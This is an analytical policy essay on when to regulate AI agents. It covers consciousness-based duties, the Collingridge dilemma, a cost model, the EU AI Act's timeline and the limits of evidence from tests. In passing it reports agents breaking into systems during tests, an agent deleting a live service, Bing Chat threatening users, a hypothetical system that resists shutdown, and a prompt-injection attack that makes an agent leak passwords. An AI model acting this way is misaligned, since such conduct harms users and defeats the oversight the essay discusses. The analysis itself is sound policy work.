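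McClelland suggests asking whether a system has any states that would feel good or bad *if* it were conscious. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so we know they don't experience colour, whether or not they are conscious. Similarly, we wouldn't need to worry about an AI system suffering if it had no such states, even if we couldn't tell whether it was conscious. Researchers will still argue over which states qualify, but they can hope to make progress on that question.

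In *When Should We Protect AI?*, Mikeda (2026) sets out duties to AI systems that grow with the evidence. Weak signs of consciousness call for little more than keeping records and avoiding gratuitous harm. She finds only weak signs in present language models and in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Strong evidence that a system has a continuing sense of self would require protecting it from termination and memory erasure, and strong evidence of agency would create a duty not to interfere with it.

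People who fear AI agents want an authority that can order a shutdown, and developers who monitor their agents and change them. They also want experiments like Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5 with altered evidence. Mikeda counts every running copy of a system as a separate subject, so if the model were sentient, Anthropic would have created and deceived a new subject with each rerun.

Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) propose the opposite default in *A Human-Centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty*. They would presume that AI is not conscious, put the burden of proof on those who claim it is, and place human interests first when these conflict with AI's. They imagine an AI system malfunctioning during a critical infrastructure emergency while its operators hesitate to shut it down because a social media campaign has called shutdown a violation of its rights.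 A company might also design its systems to seem conscious in order to shift liability onto them. The danger of delay is real, but the presumption resolves the conflict by discounting possible harm to AI, much as a surgeon might ignore the risk of resistant bacteria.

In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) uses the principle to support limited legal personhood for advanced AI, without assuming that it is conscious. Each system would operate through a company with a defined purpose, inside a human-controlled holding company that bears ultimate liability. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has warned that companies run by algorithms would help people evade responsibility. Brensing's holding company is meant to prevent this by keeping humans in charge, so it offers the system little protection from them.

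A rule against any act with a realistic chance of gravely harming a sentient being would fail Steel's consistency test. It would forbid shutting down an AI system that may be able to suffer, and also forbid leaving it on if it may kill people. Mikeda avoids part of this problem because, when there is moderate evidence of agency, she asks people to respect a system's goals only where this is compatible with safety. Some precautions would protect both people and AI systems. Operators could stop a system at once but keep the stored model, so that the shutdown need not be final. A limit on building agents with lasting goals and states that might amount to suffering would protect people from the agents and spare the agents from exploitation. For a dangerous system that is already running, a legislature would have to decide beforehand which concern operators should address first. It could, for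 instance, require them to shut the system down and review its treatment afterwards, since they may have only minutes to act, too little time to settle whether it can feel.

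## Why rules made afterwards may come too late

Precaution lets a legislature act without certainty, but the legislature may still prefer to wait if it can fix problems later. It may not be able to, because laws take years to pass and enforce, while AI agents improve within months. People also often depend on a technology by the time they know what it does.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge of Aston University described how this dependence makes technology hard to regulate in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, a government can easily change a technology's course but doesn't know enough about the harm to justify doing so. By the time it does, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and change is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary of the early stage: "when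 change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

In *When to Regulate AI*, the legal scholar Chesterman illustrates the dilemma with the car. A British Royal Commission studied the dangers of cars in 1906, when the main one seemed to be the dust they threw up. Transport now produces about a quarter of the carbon dioxide from energy use. A strict law in 1906 would have made Britain's roads cleaner without helping the climate.

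Chesterman accepts that a threat to humanity's existence could justify a ban on research into general AI, like the restrictions on biological weapons. No major jurisdiction had backed such a ban when he wrote, either because the threat did not seem immediate or because governments feared that the research would move abroad. But if rules address only nearer threats, regulators may never catch up, because technology can change exponentially while law tends to change in small steps.

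Collingridge thought control was still possible, but he put little faith in better forecasts. He wanted decisions to be correctable, so that mistakes would be found quickly and cost little to undo. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list some of his methods, which include keeping several technical options available, making a system less sensitive to error, and preferring many small units to a few huge ones. A hospital would follow this advice if it kept enough trained staff to manage without its AI agents for a month. But spare staff cost money, and a hospital that competes on price will be tempted to let them go. The frontier AI industry, with its few developers and enormous data centres, is close to the opposite of what Collingridge recommended.

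Societies have controlled technology better since 1980 than his dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that rich democracies put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up. They could do so because pollutants behave in familiar ways even when the engine is new, and because the case for control becomes easier to win as an industry grows. Aviation and nuclear power also have good safety records. Their risks are harder to analyse, but they arise in relatively few facilities, where engineers can build in several layers of protection.

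The article acknowledges that late rules succeed only if nothing collapses before they catch up. It also lists the kinds of risk that societies have managed badly: those with newly discovered causes, those that depend on how people react, and those that come from vague and expanding capabilities. AI agents fit this list well. Yet part of the danger is familiar, since security staff have dealt with break-ins for decades, and a few frontier developers are easier to supervise than millions of drivers. Late rules therefore have a fair chance of catching up with agents that break into computers. Regulators would have no such experience to draw on for a system that keeps a harmful goal and evades shutdown.

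### Keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that delay has a value of its own when a choice is permanent and better information is coming. Suppose a dam would earn 3 this year and 3 next year. The valley it would flood is worth nothing this year, and next year it will be worth either 10 or nothing, with equal chances. A government that has to choose now between building and never building will build, because the dam would earn 6 and the valley's expected value is 5.

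A government that can wait a year does better, even if it isn't averse to risk. If the valley turns out to be worth 10, the government keeps it. If not, it builds and earns 3. The average is 6.5, compared with 6 from building at once.

Supporters of early regulation think that releasing AI agents is hard to undo, but their opponents can say the same about passing a statute. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) observe that regulations are harder to undo than people expect, and they cite a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, but to hire experts, set up secure testing and obtain the legal authority to act later. This preparation takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late.

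Both sides can therefore appeal to option value. Which side has the better claim depends on whether a needless law is harder to undo than the harm from an unregulated system.

### A model of when to act

The inequality near the start of this discussion put the whole cost of regulating early into one number, *C*. That cost has two parts, because an early rule costs something at once and, if it turns out to be needless, may go on costing something for years. The symbols in a fuller version are:

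- *p*, the chance that the system is dangerous
- *q*, the chance that a dangerous system does its harm before a late rule binds
- *L*, the loss if it does
- *c*, the immediate cost of an early rule
- *s*, the chance that legislators never repeal a needless rule
- *k*, the later cost of a needless rule that stays

Assume that later regulation of a dangerous system costs the same amount, *R*, whether or not an early rule came first. The expected cost of acting early is then *c* + *pR* + (1 − *p*)*sk*, and the expected cost of waiting is *pR* + *pqL*. The *pR* appears in both, so acting early wins if

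*c* + (1 − *p*)*sk* < *pqL*

Take invented values of 5 per cent for *p*, 20 per cent for *q*, 1,000 for *L*, 5 for *c*, 50 per cent for *s* and 5 for *k*. Acting early costs 7.4 and waiting costs 10, so the legislature should act early. If *k*, the cost of a needless rule in later years, is 20 instead, acting early costs 14.5 and the legislature should wait. The answer changes when *k* passes about 10.5, even though the danger and the speed of the legislature stay the same.

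A legislature can also influence *s*, the chance that a needless rule survives. With *k* at 20, acting early becomes the better choice again if *s* falls below about 26 per cent. An expiry date might lower *s* that far, though legislators can renew an expiring law out of habit.

Each of these numbers is a simplification. Using a single *p* means classing AI as either dangerous or safe, although it may be nearly certain to do modest damage and unlikely to do enormous damage. Suppose AI also has a 90 per cent chance of causing a loss of 20, and half of that harm would occur before a late rule took effect. That adds 9 to the expected loss from waiting, bringing it to 19. If one early rule would prevent both kinds of harm, the legislature should therefore act even with *k* at 20.

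The formula assumes that an early rule would prevent all of the loss *L*. In the favourable case, a rule that prevents less than about 74 per cent of the expected loss isn't worth its cost. A law written before anyone has seen the harm may well prevent less than that, as the case of dust and the 1906 commission suggests. The immediate cost *c* also combines a company's paperwork with a patient's delayed medicine, which fall on different people.

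The later loss *k* probably depends on *L*. A more capable agent can do more damage if it is dangerous, but restricting it needlessly also wastes more if it is safe. Someone who expects AI to become very powerful should therefore increase both numbers, and it isn't obvious which side of the inequality grows faster.

The hardest number to estimate may be *q*, because it depends on politics as well as technology. Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect* that major change in the institutions of world order requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the United Nations followed the Second. If legislators act only after the harm has struck, *q* is close to 1 for that harm, and with the other values unchanged the loss from waiting would be 50. A smaller crisis beforehand would lower *q* if it frightened legislators enough to act. OpenAI's July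 break-in has not yet had that effect on Congress. Chesterman also gives a hopeful example, the Montreal Protocol, through which governments acted swiftly to protect the ozone layer.

### What economists' models add

The formula assumes that people will eventually learn whether a system is dangerous, and that nothing they do changes how soon they learn it. Economists who have modelled the timing question disagree about this.

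Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back, and the damage they do will grow as the technology grows more powerful. Nobody knows at the start whether the harm will come, but each year without it makes it less likely.

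The best policy in this economy is to adopt the new technology slowly at first and faster later. In one example, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful at the start, and the harm takes 20 years on average to appear. The damage is one to five times a sector's output, and each sector has a 50 per cent chance of being unable to escape it. If the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. Under the formula, only about 3 per cent of sectors should have switched after 20 years, when the chance that the technology is harmful has fallen to about 8 per cent.

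If the technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement favours a longer wait because the damage also grows faster, and a short delay hardly reduces the total benefit when the economy grows this fast. This result depends heavily on the damage being permanent. At a discount rate of 4 per cent a year, damage that begins at 1 a year and grows forever at 2.6 per cent is equivalent to a loss of about 71 today. If it grows at 3.8 per cent, the equivalent loss is 500. If people could repair the damage after ten years, the case for waiting so long would be much weaker.

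Firms in the model switch to the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could correct this, but it would generally have to differ by sector. A simpler policy is to close the most dangerous sectors to the technology until the risk has fallen and leave the others open. Acemoglu and Lensman see their results as support for the EU AI Act's approach of placing heavier duties on high-risk uses.

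In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) uses the term "lab learning" for cases where people learn about a technology's harms over time, whether or not anyone uses it. Gans considers the opposite case, in which harm comes to light only through use, so the more people use AI, the more likely they are to discover what is wrong with it.

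An example with invented numbers in his two-period model shows why it matters whether people can give AI up. AI brings a benefit of 1 per period if everybody uses it, and has a 35 per cent chance of also doing damage of 3. The later period counts nine-tenths as much as the earlier one. If nobody could learn whether AI does damage, nobody should adopt it, because the expected damage of 1.05 exceeds the benefit. But if everybody adopts it in the first period, they find out for certain. If they can then give it up, full adoption is worth about 0.54. If they cannot, full adoption loses about 0.1, and the best choice is for a little under half of them to adopt it, which gains about 0.09.

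The table gives Gans's general results relative to a world in which nobody can learn. An optimist here is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the damage.

| | People can give AI up later | People cannot give AI up |
|---|---|---|
| They learn from use | Adopt faster | Optimists slower, mild pessimists faster |
| They learn in the laboratory | No change | Optimists slower, pessimists no change |

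Companies seem to learn about the dangers of AI agents both from tests before release and from ordinary use. The break-ins of 2026 occurred in tests, so companies can discover a good deal about hacking before they sell anything, though properly sealed tests would have been safer. Kiro's deletion of a live service came to light in ordinary use. Gans expects laboratories to be worse at detecting harms that depend on how people respond, such as students losing motivation because a chatbot can do their assignments. A teenager's attachment to a chatbot is probably also hard to study before release. The case for early rules is therefore stronger for dangerous abilities that a test can reveal than for harms that develop slowly among users.

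In another paper, Gans finds that remedies after the event, especially liability, do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. That is plausible for an outage, but less so for a loss that exceeds everything the company owns or leaves nobody to sue.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets learning aside and asks how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. In his simple model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, but each year of use carries a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity. Americans value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption, and this multiple rises as they get richer. By this model, they should use AI until the multiple reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

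How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. If every doubling of consumption is equally welcome, AI should run for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under a standard assumption that the appeal fades faster, AI should run for only four and a half years, with a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, people should not use AI at all in either case.

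People will accept more risk if they expect AI to lengthen their lives. Jones models a single risk at the moment of adoption and assumes that the appeal of extra consumption fades at the faster rate. He finds that people should accept a chance of extinction of up to 4.9 per cent if AI brings only growth, and up to 29 per cent if it also halves the death rate. Someone who thinks AI will cure most diseases can therefore rationally accept a risk that others find appalling.

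But Jones concedes that he leaves out the option the precautionary argument recommends, which is to delay until the risk has fallen. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a forum post that extends his model, adds pauses. After the author corrected an error in the code in 2025, a pause was the best choice for some values. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. In most of his scenarios, this justifies spending at least 1 per cent of national income every year on reducing the danger, even if future generations count for nothing.

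Acemoglu, Lensman and Gans all assume that society can act on bad news immediately, to the extent that it can still give up the technology. Real legislatures are slower, and the EU's AI Act shows how much slower.

### Seven years of the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by intended use and placed the heaviest duties on uses such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. General-purpose models have no single intended use, and the draft set no separate duties for the companies that make them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the EU's member states and Parliament were still revising the text. Negotiators added a chapter on general-purpose models before they reached a political agreement in December 2023. If legislators had finished in 2022, they might have left that chapter out.

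In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) find that the Act covers agents in principle but fits them badly, because legislators drafted it before highly capable agents appeared. Its accuracy requirement assumes that an answer is right or wrong, but an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, so there may be no single right answer. The Act also obliges model developers to address misuse, while companies that build agents on those models have only general cybersecurity duties. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that get a visiting agent to hand over its user's passwords, but the Act's list of attacks does not include this.

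The Act's rules on human oversight require a way to stop a system, but stopping an agent does not cancel the orders it has already placed. Gardhouse and Oueslati think officials could close many gaps like this with technical standards and guidance rather than a new statute, which supports passing a broad law early and adding the details later. But the standards for high-risk systems were also late, and were still unfinished in May 2026.

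The table compares the Act's progress with the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which by METR's measure doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. The last column shows how much longer the tasks would have become at that rate since the Act was proposed.

| Stage | Date | Months since proposal | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | April 2021 | 0 | – |
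| Statute signed | June 2024 | 38 | about 40-fold |
| Duties on general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 | about 160-fold |
| Commission can fine their developers | August 2026 | 63 | about 500-fold |
| Duties on most high-risk systems apply | December 2027 | 79 | about 2,500-fold |
| Duties on high-risk systems in regulated products apply | August 2028 | 87 | about 5,500-fold |

Progress has probably been faster than this since early 2025. METR's estimates from March 2025 and February 2026 imply that task length doubled in under three months, or about every four months if we take the bottom of the later estimate's margin of error. The Commission gained the power to fine developers 26 months after the signing of the Act. In that time, task length would grow about 13-fold at the older rate and about 90-fold if it doubled every four months.

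These multiples don't directly measure danger, and a law doesn't become obsolete each time agents improve. A duty to report serious incidents applies equally well to an agent that can do an hour's work and one that can do a week's. The comparison matters more for rules that depend on what a system can do, such as a list of attacks it must withstand.

The Act came too early in one sense, because the EU drafted it for systems with a fixed purpose and had to add general-purpose models halfway through. It also came too late, because agents were in wide use before the Commission could fine anyone, and the high-risk duties will take effect more than six years after the proposal. Legislating faster would not have solved the first problem, and waiting longer would have delayed enforcement further. The EU can move faster when a harm is specific and the remedy is simple, as it did with sexual deepfakes.

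### How much of the harm is permanent?

A rule made after the harm is too late only if nobody can repair the harm. If victims in the worked example could recover nine-tenths of the loss, waiting would lead to a loss of 1 instead of 10, so an early rule that caused an immediate loss of 5 would not be worth having.

Much of the harm that agents have done has been repairable. Amazon's customers got their service back, and Jason Lemkin's deleted database could be recovered. A company whose passwords have leaked can change them, though it can't undo a thief's knowledge of the data. Gardhouse and Oueslati warn that an agent's transactions may be impossible to undo, and that there may be no safe state to return to. Whether a loss is permanent often depends on the institutions around the agent, since a bank can refund a payment that the agent can't reverse.

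Some harm, such as death, is permanent for the people who suffer it. That is a strong reason to regulate early, but it applies equally to unsafe cars. The precautionary argument also depends on harm that continues or spreads after the law has changed.

Rules made afterwards could come too late because models can be copied. Once a company has published a model, anyone can keep a copy, and a later law can punish people for using the copies but cannot recall them. The safeguards on a Meta model were cheap to remove, which shows that a developer's own precautions may offer little protection by then. Rules on publication therefore have to be in place before a model is published, even if rules on use can come later.

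Dependence is a less absolute obstacle. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. "Unable" probably means unwilling to accept the losses, and the history of car pollution shows that governments sometimes do accept them, after years of extra harm. A firm that has dismissed the staff who used to do an agent's work will lobby hard against losing the agent, so dependence both raises the cost of a late rule and delays it further. The formula above leaves this out because it uses the same *R* whether legislators act early or late. If waiting raised *R* by 100, the cost of waiting in the example would rise from 10 to 15, and the legislature should act even with *k* at 20.

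The remaining possibility is a system that prevents people from correcting it, which would turn a recoverable loss into the kind of ruin Taleb has in mind. A later law would be of little use against such a system, so the third premise is strongest in this case. It also has the least evidence here, because nobody has reported a system like this.

### Could emergency powers shorten the delay?

A legislature might pass a short statute now that lets an official halt an AI system for, say, 30 days while a court or the legislature decides what to do next. Aviation regulators already have a similar power. In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the aircraft's second fatal crash. It had not done so after the first, less than five months earlier. Because the agency already had the legal power, it did not have to wait years for Congress to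 act, but it still had to decide that the evidence was good enough.

Suppose that an emergency power, with the staff to use it, costs 2 and reduces *q* from 20 to 8 per cent. The expected loss falls from 10 to 4, for a total cost of 6. That is better than waiting without the power or adopting the early rule in either version of the example (7.4 and 14.5). If the power reduces *q* only to 17 per cent, the total is 10.5, which is worse than waiting without it. The value of the power therefore depends on whether officials would learn of the danger in time and be able to stop it.

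This is close to what Winter and Bullock recommend. They think governments should spend almost any amount on preparation, because the stakes are so high and the burden on companies would be negligible. But officials can't prepare for dangers that only the companies know about, and a company may prefer not to reveal them. Preparation therefore has to include some binding duties, such as the duty to disclose safety policies in the Californian and New York laws that Winter and Bullock cite with approval.

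A government could also abuse an emergency power to punish a company that had refused it a favour, so the statute would need a time limit and quick review by a court. An emergency order would reach only companies within the country's jurisdiction, and it would not affect copies of the AI that others already had.

Detecting an attack quickly may matter more than any of this. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began. Until then, an official with the power to stop the agents would have had no reason to use it. A rule requiring such tests to be monitored could have led to a warning before the break-in, but only if the rule had been in force when the tests began.

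## Waiting for proof that AI is dangerous

A legislator may accept that late rules can fail and still want evidence of the danger before burdening a useful industry. The strength of that position depends on what counts as evidence, who can collect it, and whether it can arrive in time.

### The case for a high standard of evidence

In September 2024, while California's governor was deciding whether to sign a bill on frontier models, 17 academics published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risk should meet a high standard. They did not define the phrase, but it presumably includes a ban and probably doesn't include a duty to publish test results. They worried that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risk could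 do more harm than good.

One proposal is for researchers to measure *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with older technology such as a search engine. Suppose that 100 people a year try to make a poison, and that 2 would succeed using a search engine and 3 would succeed using a chatbot. The chatbot's marginal risk is the one extra poisoning a year. This measure is sensible for misuse, but it gives little reassurance about AI that acts on its own. Search engines don't break into companies' computers on their own, so nearly all of the risk of AI doing so is marginal risk.

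Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, uses "marginal risk" more narrowly, to mean a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy. His example is the computer worm, which arrived with the internet. He wants governments to keep to the existing rules for computer systems until someone understands the marginal risks of AI. A chatbot that doubled the amount of fraud would pose a marginal risk under the first definition, but it might not under Casado's, because fraud is an old class of harm.

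His best evidence is a record of false alarms. Many people called OpenAI's early model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with, he says, minimal effects on security. People also expected deepfakes to skew the 2024 US presidential election, but he knew of no meaningful example. Casado invests in technology companies at Andreessen Horowitz, and Fortune (2024) reported that he told a conference he clearly had a bias and should not drive the conversation. The false alarms were real despite his bias, and they are a good reason to discount the next prediction of disaster somewhat, though less so if the next system can do things GPT-2 could not.

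Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to KQED, the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could hold them liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He warned that this would give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous, as he thought they might. He wrote that any Californian law "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

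Newsom's two demands are compatible only if evidence short of a catastrophe would be enough, and he did not say what that evidence would be. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he instead announced that he would work on an empirical analysis of frontier models with researchers including Fei-Fei Li, one of the 17 academics. In a statement published by the California State Senate, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, complained that Newsom's message called the risks urgent while Newsom asked everyone to move with caution. Wiener also denied that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

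SB 1047 may not have been highly committal. According to thezvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. Liability made it more than a disclosure law, but it was still much less restrictive than a ban.

By July 2025 Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors had developed their position further. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation, and concluded that policymakers should act while evidence accumulates. They recommended that governments require large AI companies to disclose their safety practices, encourage tests before release, monitor harm afterwards, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith, who can face bans or lawsuits under many companies' terms of service. The group also pointed out that health officials rely on randomised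 trials, while economic officials accept theory and forecasts. Nobody can run a randomised trial of losing control of AI, so a legislature that required one before acting would never address that danger.

### Why evidence is slow to arrive

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues discuss the evidence dilemma of whether to act on thin evidence or wait for more. They attribute it to unequal access to information and to gaps in science. For example, developers cannot always predict what a new model will do.

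Even perfect evidence that AI is dangerous would not remove companies' incentives to release it too early. A legislature that waited until it had proof would still have to change those incentives, and would have less time to do so.

Someone also has to gather the evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the existing evidence is biased, so a policy that follows it closely will systematically neglect some dangers.

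The first obstacle to proof is that AI companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the technical and managerial choices behind it. Such a report would have helped other researchers and embarrassed the company. OpenAI and Anthropic did publish detailed accounts of the break-ins of summer 2026, but they chose what to include.

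Some harms are also harder to measure than others. A developer can train a language model to stop making hostile statements about an ethnic group and count how often it still does, but the model may still associate the group with bad things in subtler ways that are difficult to count. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general ability. Developers can easily count the tasks an AI agent completes, but finding out whether a goal persists from one task to the next is much harder.

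Harms without precedent leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the tenth killed its crew, and the good record was one reason engineers neglected the warnings. Nine safe flights are weaker evidence than they seem, because even with a 1 in 10 chance of disaster on every flight, a run of nine would still have been 39 per cent likely. One objection is that Casper and colleagues chose this example knowing how it ended, and that most machines with a good safety record remain safe. But Casado also argues from a good record when he cites years of harmless models, and that argument is only as strong as the resemblance between those models and the next ones.

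Researchers may also look for the wrong things. Work on AI fairness has focused on race and gender in Western countries and paid less attention to caste or to India's 22 official languages. An analysis of 100 influential machine learning papers found that they stressed performance far more often than users' rights.

### Industry money and the tobacco parallel

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 17 academics behind the 2024 statement had links to for-profit companies that the statement did not disclose. A note added in October 2024 said several of them had unlisted affiliations but gave no details. The 2025 version lists such links.

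An undisclosed interest is a reason to check an argument more carefully, but not to reject it. Researchers who warn about AI can have interests too, if their grants depend on people taking the danger seriously. Funding matters more for its effect on which studies get done, because readers can check a published argument but not an experiment that nobody paid for.

Casper and colleagues then compare calls for evidence about AI with earlier campaigns against regulation. They print three statements with the subject blanked out and invite readers to guess the source. One is from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from a 1990 paper against acting on climate change, and the third is from a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047.

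The exercise shows that the wording is similar, but people who rightly resisted a baseless scare would have used the same words. The fossil-fuel companies behaved badly because they misled the public while their internal reports anticipated severe harm. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* notes that the parallel is also limited because some leaders of AI companies openly stress the dangers of their own products, though it adds the cynical explanation that they hope regulators will rely on them for guidance. The comparison therefore fits a company that conceals its test results much better than it fits a professor who asks for more tests.

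US agencies usually invite written comments from the public before they issue a rule, and these comments offer a more direct way to check how industry uses evidence. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and counted the sources each one cited. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Only private individuals cited less than businesses.

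Tran and colleagues were looking for "information capture", in which companies gain control of a regulator by flooding it with technical material. They found little evidence that comments alone do this. They also say the thin sourcing conflicts with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy, and they suspect those calls may be a delaying tactic.

The numbers don't fully support that suspicion. Citation counts don't measure the quality of a source or the truth of a claim, and a company may know something from its own operations that it can't cite an article for. Trade associations, which usually speak for industry, cited laws and government documents more than twice as often as individual firms did, so firms may leave the sourcing to them. The comments also don't cover lobbying, testimony or the press, where companies have more influence. Still, the study undercuts the picture of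 businesses as the careful empiricists in this debate, because they mostly cited websites when they had a formal opportunity to give evidence to a regulator.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose resolving this problem by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. *Process* rules limit how developers go about their work, and the equivalent for food is a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because governments come to understand the danger through such rules.

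Their list of 15 goals includes a register of frontier models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of these goals, and that Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

This is a good answer to Casado, who wants no new rules until someone understands the marginal risks. If nobody has to report what their systems do, we may never understand those risks. But it hardly answers Bommasani and his co-authors, who asked for a high standard of evidence only for highly committal policy. They recommended studying transparency requirements in 2024, and by 2025 they were recommending that governments adopt some. Casper and colleagues concede most of what the other side asked for on bans and limits. The two camps differ mainly in emphasis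 and in how far they trust companies.

The concession creates a difficulty for the precautionary argument, which calls for rules that bind before AI can act on its own. A legislature can adopt binding process rules now, but a rule that only requires documents doesn't stop anything. The goal on shutdown, for instance, would have developers document whether they have a procedure for shutting down their systems and, if so, what it is, so a company with none could comply by saying that.

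Casper and colleagues would reply that documents affect companies' behavior indirectly. Without a duty to keep records, companies have a reason not to write dangers down, and their lawyers advise them not to, because an engineer's email about a defect can later help persuade a jury. If the law requires records and lets a court compare them with other developers' records, a company that admits it has no shutdown procedure takes a serious legal risk.

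That reply is plausible, but it weakens the claim that process rules require little more than paperwork. If a record can lose a company a lawsuit, the company will change what it builds, which is the purpose of substantive rules. The line between the two kinds of rule is also less clear than the comparison with food suggests. A duty to commission an outside assessment is a process rule, but it works as a temporary ban if the developer may not release the model until the assessor has finished. SB 1047 combined both kinds by requiring safety plans and attaching liability to harm.

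Companies may fear that reports will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded legislators, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from information. They are right if the reports are honest and legislators read them carefully. A legislature can also overreact to a report of one alarming incident, but it can overreact just as easily to news coverage of it.

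### What a test can show

Even with full disclosure, much of the evidence would come from tests, and it is far easier to show by testing that a model can do something than that it can't. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent standard, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about one time in 20. A criminal who can make a thousand attempts may need only one success.

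Test results also depend on the conditions of the test. In its standard measure of hacking ability, AISI stopped each attempt after 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI called this limit relatively low and thought models might do much better with more tokens.

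Later results support this. On 1 December 2026 AISI published its findings from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every run they completed. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 2.5 million tokens would have stopped that run after about 3 per cent of its tokens, and the model would have looked incapable.

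The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI spent five months building the network and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. A regulator who had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's failure would have been wrong one generation later. Results can also change between versions of the same model. In May, a month after the first version of Claude Mythos Preview came out, a newer version solved an exercise that no model had solved before. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* describes a substantial gap between the early version that AISI first reviewed and the final one.

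Success in a test also falls short of proof. Zero Energy had no human defenders, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Anyone who demands that proof can fairly say it is still missing. Only an attack on a real organisation with its defenders at work would supply it, and a legislature that waits for an unauthorised attack of that kind will act only after the harm has occurred.

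Tests before release are also poor predictors of how models behave after release. In one study described in the *International AI Safety Report*, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about the same as before on standard tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the opposite gap. Models that reasoned a lot about what a test was measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Still, the models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in use. Tests may therefore show which of two models is worse without showing how often either will misbehave.

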